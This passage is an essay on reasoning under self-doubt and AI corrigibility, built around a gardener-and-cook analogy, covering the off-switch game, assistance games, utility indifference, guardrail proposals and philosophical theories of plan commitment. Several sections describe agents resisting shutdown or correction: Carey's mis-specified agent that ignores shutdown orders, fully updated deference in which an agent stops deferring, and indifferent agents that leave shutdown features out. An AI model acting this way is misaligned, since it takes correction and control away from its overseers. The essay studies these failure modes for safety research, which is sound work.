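The disagreement is easier to see with a hundred gardeners who have all calculated that their channels will work. Someone tells them that calculations like theirs are often wrong, and in fact only thirty of the channels are sound. Each gardener can borrow a water tank worth 25 instead of digging. They average 20 if they all ignore the warning and dig, and 25 if they all heed it. The thirty with sound channels each lose 65 by heeding it, and Lasonen-Aarnio could say that they may have known their channels would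 work. But none of them can tell from the inside that they belong to the thirty, so heeding the warning is still the better policy. The two views differ more about what the thirty should believe than about how a designer should want a gardener to act.

To discount a plan without finding the error, an agent can consider separately what to expect if its reasoning worked and if it didn't. Let r be the probability that the reasoning worked. The probability that the plan is sound is then

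r × P(sound if the reasoning worked) + (1 − r) × P(sound if it didn't).

Suppose the channel is 90% likely to work if the gardener's calculation can be trusted. If the calculation is worthless, the chance is perhaps 10%, about the same as for a ditch dug without measuring. If similar calculations have gone wrong three times out of four, r is 1/4, and the probability that the channel is sound is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. This is the figure from the original example, and the gardener can use it the same way to choose between digging, surveying and stopping.

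The estimate of r has to come from something other than the calculation itself, such as a record of past results. Otherwise the gardener could dismiss every warning, including correct ones, by arguing that its calculation shows the channel is sound and so anyone who doubts the calculation must be wrong.

A general doubt also affects the alternatives. If the gardener used the same unreliable arithmetic to work out that the tank was worth 25, it should discount that figure too. For the same reason, Loosemore's five facts aren't by themselves a reason to stop, but they are a reason to prefer options whose value depends less on long chains of reasoning. Carrying a bucket of water to a thirsty plant is hard to get wrong, and if it doesn't help, the gardener can try something else.

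Checking is harder for an agent in this position. If the gardener repeats the calculation in the same way, it may repeat the mistake, and a check that always agrees with the original is useless. The gardener also cannot simply rely on Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent will interpret what it learns correctly. In an example from Pettigrew, a man's handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre, with equal probability. If you ask about it, he says "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can take a bet that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Without asking, you would refuse, since the bet loses a third of a unit on average. If you ask and take the answer at face value, either answer makes teal 50% likely, so you always accept, which is worse than not asking. A more careful listener would realise that he says "teal or ochre" only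 when the handkerchief is ochre, and would gain from asking.

The gardener may also distrust its estimate of its own reliability, since that estimate comes from its own reasoning. But it can act without settling every doubt. With the tank available, finishing the channel is better only if r is above about 0.31. If the gardener's record suggests that r is between 0.1 and 0.3, it should stop digging, and a more precise estimate wouldn't change that. If r could be on either side of 0.31, the gardener would benefit most from a check that doesn't share its faults, such as letting some water into the channel to see which way it runs, or asking the cook.

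## Agents designed to treat their own objective as uncertain

If designers give the gardener the goal of doing whatever the cook would prefer, and leave it unsure what that is, then misunderstanding her is a mistake by the gardener's own standard. Researchers call this arrangement an assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists its three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Such a robot would have its own reason to run something like Loosemore's checking code.

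### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent of this kind would let a person turn it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without approval, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to maximize the value to the human, but only the human knows U.

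Acting at once has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is above 0, so waiting is worth

E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So the robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and it does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is Good's theorem with the human's decision as the free evidence.

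Suppose the gardener is thinking of picking every strawberry today. There is a probability of 0.6 that the cook wants them all for jam, which would make this worth 10, and a probability of 0.4 that she is saving them for a party on Saturday, which would make it worth −10. Picking them without asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the gardener asks, the cook stops it in the bad case, so asking is worth

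0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The gardener expects her to say yes and should still ask.

Asking helps only because the cook's answer depends on what she wants. If the gardener instead picked the strawberries whenever a coin landed heads, its expected value would be only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point using lightning as an example. A robot has no reason to let a random event switch it off, because the event carries no information about whether the robot's action was a good idea.

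Real cooks make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. That is also the probability that the gardener would be wrong to go ahead on its own. When a good outcome gains as much as a bad one loses, and the gardener leans towards acting, it should ask whenever the cook is less likely to be wrong than it is. A gardener that is 99% sure should therefore ignore a cook who errs more than once in a hundred times. At the extreme, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot which is certain of the human's preferences should wait only for a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot a message about her preferences: if her rationality is limited, the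 robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

The gardener should tolerate more mistakes from the cook when the stakes are higher. Suppose ruining the party is worth −100 instead of −10. A gardener that is 99% sure about the jam expects 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 from going ahead, and 9.9 − 10.9e from asking, where e is the cook's error rate. It should now listen to a cook who is wrong up to about 9% of the time.

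### What obedience costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer to people. They say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. They also found that designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but past a certain point it made the robot less useful, especially when the robot had more actions to choose from.

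In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that learns what a human wants from a series of her orders. They proved that if the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as always obeying. The two do equally well only if she always gives the best order. For example, if a cook wants ripe strawberries but sometimes points at the wrong plant, a robot gardener that has learned her taste can do better than one that picks wherever she points.

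The result depends on the robot's model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still outperformed blind obedience. They also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate of what the human wants based on that order alone would lead it to do what the human said. With the right features, this should nearly always happen, so if it often doesn't, the robot goes on obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

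Another complication is that the human may lack information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI helping someone delete files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

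| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives them an average payoff of 1. Their average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs the old code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the new code, which might crash her computer. The AI then sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, and this is in her interest.

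Garber and colleagues show that, surprisingly, an AI can defer less when the human knows more or the AI knows less. The situation is simple only when one of them knows everything the other knows, in which case that one can make all the decisions. This is a problem for observers, because a helpful AI that acts without asking looks just like one with a bad goal.

### Doubt in the wrong place

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when an agent, unlike the one discussed so far, is not uncertain about the part of its objective that may be wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error,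 which leads the agent to believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

The faulty agent still doesn't know θ, and it knows that the human does. But it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1. Nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, so the human's orders are useless to it, including an order to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the true result is −50. This lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the 2 anyone can gain in this game, so the human would be better off not playing.

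Carey then considers hard-coding the agent to obey a shutdown command. The human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives a payoff of 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, or 0.9 on average. But the hard-coding doesn't change the faulty agent's objective, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid situations where the command works. Carey argues for a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, together with an agent that has no incentive to remove it. The module is supposed to work even if the programmers made serious mistakes elsewhere.

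The same kind of doubt appears in an earlier paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which describes an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can always tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but Soares and colleagues would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

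Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns what happens once the agent has learned all it can. In the strawberry example, the gardener gains from asking the cook only because it might be wrong about what she wants. As it learns about her, its estimate of that chance shrinks, until it expects to gain nothing by asking even a very reliable cook. A clever gardener can also foresee this. If the cook errs one time in ten, asking her is worth 5. If the gardener could instead keep control of the decision and find out for certain what she wants in some other way, and this was worth 5.5 after subtracting 0.5 for finding out, it would rather not leave the decision to her.

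Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective in their game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration". But it also calls the uncertain agent the strongest available reply to its own argument that AI systems have a reason to avoid human override whatever their goals.

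If the gardener correctly learns what the cook wants, it doesn't matter much that it has stopped deferring to her on that subject, though it might still need her for other facts, such as which guest is allergic to strawberries. The danger is that it finishes learning and is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences and announces that it will tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, and it might consult people about it for years without asking whether they want paperclips.

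I think Yudkowsky's objection and Carey's sign error show the same problem. The agent's starting assumptions determine which mistakes it thinks it could have made, and it will accept correction only for those. Uncertainty is still better than a fixed, misstated goal, because a designer who can't write down the right goal may be able to write down a range of goals that includes it. But the designer has to get both the range and the rule for learning from people right. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent won't keep running when a vigilant human would ask it to stop, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the agent knows everything the human observes and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

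### Making a fixed goal indifferent to correction

Soares and colleagues instead looked for a way to make an agent with a fixed and possibly flawed goal corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In their model, the agent has a shutdown button. It should pursue its normal goal unless somebody presses the button, and then it should shut down. It should neither prevent anyone from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

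The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the reward is too small, the agent will try to prevent the press, and if it is too large, the agent will try to bring it about. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the agent indifferent between the two outcomes. Soares and colleagues do this by adding a correction to the value of shutting down:

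correction = (expected value if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of shutting down).

Suppose the gardener expects a utility of 20 from carrying on with the flamethrower and 3 from shutting down. The correction is 17, so it now expects 20 either way. If jamming the button would lower its utility by 1, it would expect 19 from jamming it and 20 from leaving it alone, so it leaves it alone.

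This gardener stops when the cook presses the button, but not because it has learned anything about its plan. It has no reason to ask her opinion, and until then it behaves exactly like a gardener that is sure she will never press the button. A gardener that is uncertain about its goal might put down the flamethrower as soon as she looks alarmed.

Another drawback of indifference is that the agent has no incentive to keep the shutdown button working, just as it has none to disable it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines respond to the shutdown command took even a little extra effort, the agent would leave that feature out.

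The correction can also distort the agent's choices. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10. The correction gives the agent that same expected value when it has to shut down. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

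Soares and colleagues considered the problem far from solved. They couldn't say how much effort an agent should put into preserving its shutdown behaviour, since an agent that put this above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Ideally, they wanted a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed, but they said nobody was close to formalising this.

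*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of utility functions is enough to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues devised. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that the method is lexicographic and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. In a lexicographic ranking, a lower priority only breaks ties among options that are equally good by the higher ones, so a gardener that ranked a working off switch above strawberries wouldn't give up the switch for any number of strawberries. This avoids the problem with the building-site software, because keeping the switch is now one of the agent's goals. But the designers have to define a working switch correctly, and Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent whose other goals conflict with a safety rule has an incentive to look for cases that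 the rule's definition doesn't cover.

### Caution about unfamiliar plans

An agent could also defer because its situation is new, without working out what people want. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but which starts out believing it could receive a very large negative reward, −L. After long experience of good rewards, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour is safe, but it can't be as confident about anything unprecedented.

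For example, let L be 1,000, and suppose the agent thinks that an unfamiliar plan has a 1% chance of leading to −1,000 from then on. Even if the plan would otherwise earn the maximum reward, its expected value is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01,

so the agent prefers to go on doing something familiar that earns 0.8. If the value of its best option falls to −1 or lower, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another AI, until its confidence returns. It also lets mentors take over at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from them.

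Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. They also proved that, for events with a simple enough description, the agent's own optimising never causes one that a mentor hasn't caused first. If setting fire to a strawberry bed counts as simple, and no mentor has done it, the agent won't be the first. This helps an agent with unreliable reasoning, because it can recognise an unfamiliar situation without finding the faulty step. But no computer could run this idealised agent exactly, and it is only as safe as its mentors.

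*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating prediction from action by building a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that statements are true and has no goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. When an instruction is ambiguous, it is supposed to average over all the plausible readings instead of choosing one.

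Suppose the cook has told the gardener not to damage the garden, and the gardener wants to use its flamethrower to clear weeds from a path. This would scorch the paving but wouldn't kill her plants. There is an 80% chance that she meant only that the gardener shouldn't kill her plants, and a 20% chance that she would also object to scorched paving. A system that assumed the more likely meaning would predict no harm. A Scientist AI would put the probability of harm at 20%, and a guardrail with a 5% limit would block the plan. This works even if the gardener has no doubts about its goal, because the guardrail decides whether the plan goes ahead.

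As stated in the proposal, the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) replies that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent, and argues that a less capable filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt.

There is also the possibility that the predictor develops goals of its own during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to rule this out by never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its predictions once people use them. They also label most of its training text as claims that somebody made, so that a sentence expressing a wish to survive becomes a fact about its author and not something to imitate. They then prove a bound:

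probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, which are unlikely to arise by chance and which training does not reward.

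The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes from lack of data or computing power, people who misuse the predictor, or the safety of agents that developers build around it.

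## Reasons to stick to a plan without reopening it

When the gardener learned that it might have misjudged the slope of its channel, it compared the value of finishing, surveying and stopping. If it did this every time it had a doubt, it would spend the summer calculating and the strawberries would dry out. People usually decide in advance what to do on Sunday, and when Sunday comes they do it without reconsidering. Several philosophers think this is rational, even in some cases where the agent would drop the plan if it reconsidered.

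### Why agents with limited time make plans

In Bratman's (1987) planning theory, intentions are parts of larger, unfinished plans. Thinking takes time, so it helps an agent to do some of it in advance rather than decide everything at the last minute. An agent also needs its later actions to fit with one another and with other people's actions.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of his plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has to decide how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would conflict with his plan to meet an old friend, so he only has to choose between a cab and a bus. He saves effort by treating the flight and the meeting as settled.

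You have to reconsider a plan if you learn that you can't carry it out, but not if you learn of another point in its favour. Bratman is most interested in the cases in between, where you can still carry out the plan but might now choose differently. Suppose you chose the theatre over a piano concert, and when you arrive you find that the tickets cost more than you expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. If the quartet is only slightly better and switching would mean rearranging dinner with friends, it can be reasonable to see the play, even though you would have picked the quartet if you had started from scratch.

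You usually can't tell whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing much of the reconsidering. Bratman therefore judges the habit instead of the single case. A habit of leaving plans alone is reasonable if, over the long run, it serves your desires well enough. If such a habit keeps you from reconsidering, your failure to reconsider is reasonable too, even if a second look would have helped this time.

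Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that over a season the gardener sees 100 signs that one of its plans might be wrong. Reconsidering costs 1 each time, and in four cases it would lead to a plan worth 10 more. Reconsidering every time is worth

4 × 10 − 100 × 1 = −60,

so the gardener would do better never to reconsider anything. But suppose that five of the signs are specific, such as water running the wrong way along a channel, and that these five include three of the four cases where a better plan exists. A habit of reconsidering only after specific signs is worth

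3 × 10 − 5 × 1 = 25.

A gardener who habitually ignores most doubts about her plans will sometimes miss a bad plan, but she is still right to have the habit, because reconsidering a plan at every doubt would take too much time and effort. This reason doesn't justify ignoring a doubt that identifies a specific flaw in the plan.

Steady habits also make an agent easier to work with. If you rarely cancel lunch, your friends will make more effort to meet you. Someone starting to write a book can more easily justify the early sacrifices if they know they won't give up at the first excuse.

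Bratman saw that his theory might justify sticking to obviously bad plans. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had raised a similar problem for people who follow moral rules because the rules have good consequences. Suppose you made a promise to a dying person on a desert island, and breaking it would clearly have the best consequences. If you accept the rule about promises only because of its consequences, keeping this one looks like what Smart called "superstitious rule-worship". An agent that stuck to an obviously bad plan because sticking to plans is generally a good habit would be making the same mistake. Bratman therefore limits his theory. An agent must reconsider its plan when it is obvious to it that it would do better to drop the plan, even after counting the time and effort of rethinking, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgment.

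Suppose the gardener lets some water into its half-finished channel, and the water runs back towards the stream. There might just be a bump in the ditch, but the slope is probably wrong. Until now the gardener could reasonably ignore the general worry that its calculations sometimes fail. With a water tank standing ready, Bratman's theory no longer lets it ignore the problem. It may still decide to finish the channel, since reconsidering a plan doesn't commit anyone to dropping it. (None of this helps with a misstated goal, since for Bratman practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying the agent's own rational desires.)

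Bratman makes an exception for machines. Smart's problem arises when the same agent has to justify both the habit and the particular act. A planning machine's designer has to justify only the habit, and can build in whichever one works best overall, even if the machine will sometimes carry on when it can clearly see that it should stop. Such a machine would resemble Loosemore's gardener, which understands that its plan came from bad programming and goes ahead anyway. The designer's choice would explain the machine's persistence and might be sensible. But a sensible designer would also have to do the calculation above, and might well include an instruction to reconsider when a fault is obvious.

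### Resolutions and the questions they close

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defends a stronger kind of persistence. He describes a resolution as an intention that an agent forms partly to defeat desires it expects to have later. A smoker who resolves to quit knows that tomorrow a single cigarette will seem harmless. If she reconsiders then, she may sincerely conclude that she ought to smoke it. Refusing then seems irrational, because she would be acting against her own judgment.

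Holton's solution is that she can avoid reopening the question. To reconsider a resolution, she has to suspend it, and if she does that while tempted, she will find it hard to reinstate. Holton compares this to taking the bolts off a sluice just to feel the force of the water. She can safely remind herself of the resolution and her reasons for it, as long as she doesn't suspend it. He finds support in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could ring a bell and get one cookie or wait for an adult and get two. The children who held out occasionally told themselves what they were waiting for, but mostly they sang, covered their eyes or invented games. Children who could see the cookies did far worse, and Holton thinks this is because seeing them made the children reconsider.

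On this view, a resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reopen the question when a craving prompts her to, but much less reason to stick to her resolution once she has reopened the question. This helps Holton with a problem that Bratman calls bootstrapping: if deciding to do something were enough to create a reason for doing it, people could give themselves reasons to do anything. Bales and Handfield (2021) argue more directly that resolutions do provide reasons. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) questions how resolutions could withstand temptation. Philosophers often describe a resolution as an intention plus a second intention or desire to stick to it, but temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that it isn't clear why the second part should hold any better than the first.

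Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, distinguishes a person who doesn't reconsider her plan, although she would change her mind if she did, from one who reconsiders, concludes that she ought to change course, and carries on anyway. Holton thinks only the second is irrational. For example, someone defending a ship may learn from her instruments that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. If she waited and calculated, she could find the attacker and fire one missile. But she expects more attacks, so she decides to cover the whole arc with a barrage at the best moment, and turns her attention elsewhere. It is rational for her not to reconsider, even though she knows that doing so would lead her to a more economical plan.

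This defence doesn't help an agent that has already examined its plan and concluded that it should stop. It also protects resolutions mainly against desires. Holton says that someone isn't weak-willed if they drop a resolution because they have become convinced that it rested on a false premise, even if the conviction is unreasonable, provided that temptation didn't produce it. Suppose the gardener resolved to finish the channel because it knew that easier jobs in the greenhouse would start to look attractive. It can refuse to think about the greenhouse. But the water running backwards bears on whether the channel will work, and Holton says that an agent has grounds to reconsider a plan if it believes that changed circumstances have defeated the plan's purpose.

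The choice is harder when an agent has reason to distrust its new verdict as well as its old one. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) defends resolutions by treating temptation as a disagreement with one's own past judgment. The smoker was probably in a better position to judge before the craving began, but the gardener was in a worse position before seeing where the water went. If Christensen's medical resident made a diagnosis when she was rested and wants to overturn it after 36 hours awake, with no new test results, she has the kind of special reason to distrust herself that Bratman allows for. She should probably leave the diagnosis alone until a colleague can look at it. If a new result contradicts the diagnosis, her tiredness is a reason to ask for help quickly and no longer much of a reason to leave the diagnosis alone.

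### The toxin puzzle

*Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele, 1992) quotes a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but won't do any lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get paid, and if you form the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink. By then you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do it.

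Edward McClennen thinks you should be a "resolute chooser," who adopts the plan and then carries it out because a policy of doing so leads to better results. Resolute choosers end up ill for a day and a million dollars richer, while people who at each moment do what is best from then on avoid the illness but don't get the money. As *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains, he wants a plan that the agent can defend both when making it and when acting on it, so he isn't asking the later self to make a sacrifice for the earlier one.

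The obvious objection is that a past decision gives you no reason to choose what is now the worse option. By the afternoon the money is either in your account or it isn't, and drinking the toxin can't change that. Bratman accepts this objection and sees McClennen's policy as another case of Smart's problem. Holton agrees that once you reconsider, you should refuse to drink, but he is less sure whether you should reconsider. Your intention no longer has a purpose, which is a reason to reconsider. But you are reluctant because of the illness, and your resolution was meant to overcome that reluctance. He points out that if people could get the necessities of life only by passing such tests, parents would sensibly raise their children never to reopen the question.

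A more ordinary example is an exchange of favours. You help me move house this week because I have agreed to help you next week. Once you have helped, I have nothing selfish to gain by keeping my side, and if you had foreseen this, you wouldn't have helped. We both do better if I'm the kind of person who doesn't reconsider the agreement.

According to Holton's notes, Bratman later proposed a condition for when it is rational to resist a change of mind. At the end of the plan, you would have to be glad if you had stuck to it and sorry if you hadn't. A smoker who quits can pass this test, but someone who kept the million and skipped the toxin would have nothing to be sorry about. Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who is in love with both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with. It would be rational for him to commit to either and stay committed. But if he is naturally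 contented, he fails the test because he will have no regrets whichever woman he ends up with.

None of this helps the gardener much, even if McClennen is right about the toxin. The toxin drinker knows about the illness from the start, and nothing that happens overnight corrects their beliefs, whereas the gardener has discovered something it didn't know when it made its plan. The philosopher David Gauthier, quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, thinks it can be rational to keep a commitment that has become burdensome, but only if you expect your life to go better than it would have gone had you made no commitment at all. The toxin drinker easily meets this condition. The gardener fails it, because its whole project comes to −40, while borrowing the tank at the beginning would have been worth 25. (The sunk cost counts here because the test compares the whole commitment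 with never having made it.) Finishing is also worse than borrowing the tank now, and Gauthier's condition gives the gardener no reason to accept the worse option.

### How much evidence it should take to give up

People often abandon long projects because they lose confidence rather than because they give in to temptation. *Grit* (Morton and Paul, 2019) describes a graduate student who gets a poor mark for a paper she worked hard on, misses deadlines and waits longer than she expected for feedback. She still values a doctorate more than a law degree, but law school now looks safer. If she switches whenever another good option looks more likely to succeed, she will need a lot of luck to finish anything difficult.

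Morton and Paul argue that a person committed to a plan can rationally ask for stronger evidence of failure than an onlooker would. They rely on the idea that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, especially about something years away. Within that reasonable range, practical considerations can help settle how much evidence she needs before she changes her mind. A student who hasn't chosen a subject might rule out English after one disastrous essay, but once she has committed herself to physics, one bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her quit.

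They reject the idea that perseverance means refusing to reconsider, because quitting is often the right decision and someone who avoids feedback can't improve. They think the student should use her exam result to work out what she is doing badly and change how she studies. She should also keep track of her setbacks, and if the setbacks continue, she will at some point sharply lower her estimate of her chances.

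An agent's expectation of success becomes self-deception when the evidence against it is so strong that no reasonable standard would let her keep it. Morton and Paul don't think optimism is rational at that point, even if it might still be useful to her. A new commitment doesn't justify ignoring old evidence either. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't reasonably expect to become a world-class runner just because she has resolved to. Morton and Paul are also wary of letting people act as if they will succeed while believing that they won't. When failure would have serious consequences, they say, this is like accepting that a ladder is sound while believing that it isn't.

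Another account is Buchak's theory of faith, on which an agent commits to acting on a hypothesis without looking for evidence against it. Buchak allows this only if, among other things, the agent already thinks the hypothesis is very likely, which rules out an agent that thinks its plan is probably mistaken.

How much grit is wise also depends on how bad failure would be. A student from a wealthy family can risk failing a course by staying in it. A poor student who fails might lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to stay alert to every sign of trouble.

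After her bad exam, the student keeps her goal and changes her method, which is the part of this account most useful for the gardener. Evidence about a distant goal usually leaves room for hope, since many successful novelists were rejected first. Evidence about a particular method can be much clearer, as water running back along a ditch leaves less room for disagreement than a rejection letter. A gritty gardener would keep trying to water the strawberries, but might dig the channel again along a better line.

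### Projects with no last moment to stop

Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, thinks that many long activities have no particular point at which an agent ought to reconsider or give up, although the arguments so far assume that there is one. Suppose you stop in the middle of baking a cake to listen to the radio. At any point, one more minute won't ruin the cake, but if you keep listening you will never bake it. Since a cake can be more or less good and more or less late, there is no exact last moment for going back to the kitchen. Tenenbaum concludes that rationality must permit you to turn off the radio while you would still prefer to listen, and must require you to do so at some time. If you never do, your afternoon as a whole is irrational, like the would-be novelist's series of days off.

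This is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems to serve a person's concerns but the series of choices doesn't. Another example is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that gives her electric shocks. She gets $100,000 each time she moves it up one setting, and she can't move it back. She can hardly feel the difference between one setting and the next, but at the top she would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device. Decision theory implies that there is a last setting at which she may stop. Tenenbaum finds this very hard to believe, because someone whose bad back already hurt as much as the shocks at that setting could sensibly take $100,000 for an imperceptible increase in pain.

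Tenenbaum also thinks that intentions, as Bratman describes them, add no rational demands of their own, because the demands Bratman attaches to them either aren't genuine or follow from pursuing any long action. Brunero was answering this theory when he argued that people can be irrational about an intention before they act on it. His example is a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and knows she must register now, but doesn't. Tenenbaum can say that deciding to race was the first step of a long action with a gap after it. But Brunero compares this gap to the hole in a doughnut that someone has eaten, because if she never takes another step, there is no action after the gap.

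Whoever is right about intentions, the cake example shows how an agent could persist for far too long without making an obvious mistake. Suppose the gardener's channel has brought no water so far, but nothing in particular seems wrong with it. Digging another metre takes little effort and might help. The gardener could waste the whole summer reasoning this way, even though no single metre was clearly one too many.

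Specific evidence can give the agent a definite place to stop. Once the gardener knows that the channel runs uphill, digging another metre isn't a means of watering strawberries, so it is immediately a mistake. If the gardener only thinks the channel probably runs uphill, the cake example is less help, because the gardener has to weigh a risk. Tenenbaum admits that his theory seems at first to have no place for risk, and that decision theory is at its best when dealing with risk.

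## Simulated agents that must choose when to replan

Bratman suggested that the designer of a planning machine could build in whichever habit of reconsidering its plans works best overall. In the early 1990s, computer scientists began to write such habits as exact rules and test them on simulated agents, which let them measure how much an agent loses by reconsidering too often or too rarely.

### Three commitment strategies

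Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three commitment strategies in a logic that treats an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions separately. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) The strategies differ in what releases the agent from an intention. If G is the result the agent intends to bring about, then in simplified notation they are:

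- Blind: INTEND(G) until BELIEVE(G achieved)
- Single-minded: INTEND(G) until BELIEVE(G achieved) or not BELIEVE(G still possible)
- Open-minded: INTEND(G) until BELIEVE(G achieved) or not WANT(G)

Suppose the gardener intends to water the strawberries through its channel. A blindly committed gardener digs until it believes that the water is arriving. A single-minded one also stops if it concludes that the channel can't work, perhaps because it has hit solid rock. An open-minded one stops when the channel is no longer one of its own goals, for instance because a week of rain has soaked the bed. A cook's change of mind makes no difference unless the gardener cares what she thinks.

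Blind commitment is close to what Loosemore called the doctrine of logical infallibility. In this logic an agent can intend only what it believes possible, so a blindly committed gardener must keep believing that its channel can work, whatever it sees. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. They prove that a blindly committed agent must therefore eventually believe it has succeeded, because nothing else can release it from the intention. That belief may be false, so the gardener could finish the summer believing that a dry channel is full of water.

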